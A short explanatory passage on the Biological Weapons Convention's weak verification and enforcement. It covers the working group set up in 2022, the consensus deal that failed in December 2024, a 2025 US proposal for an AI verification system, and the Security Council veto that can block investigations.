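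In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group on how to strengthen it, including its compliance and verification. In December 2024 they nearly agreed to create new bodies to review scientific developments and help members cooperate, but the deal needed every member's consent and failed. The group met again in 2025. That September, Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. AI might help to spot odd patterns in trade records or scientific papers, but an accused government could easily use the system's American origin as an excuse to reject the finding.

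The BWC still has no inspectors, and its next full review by members is due by the end of 2027. Even excellent inspectors would not fix the treaty's weak procedure for responding to cheating. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.
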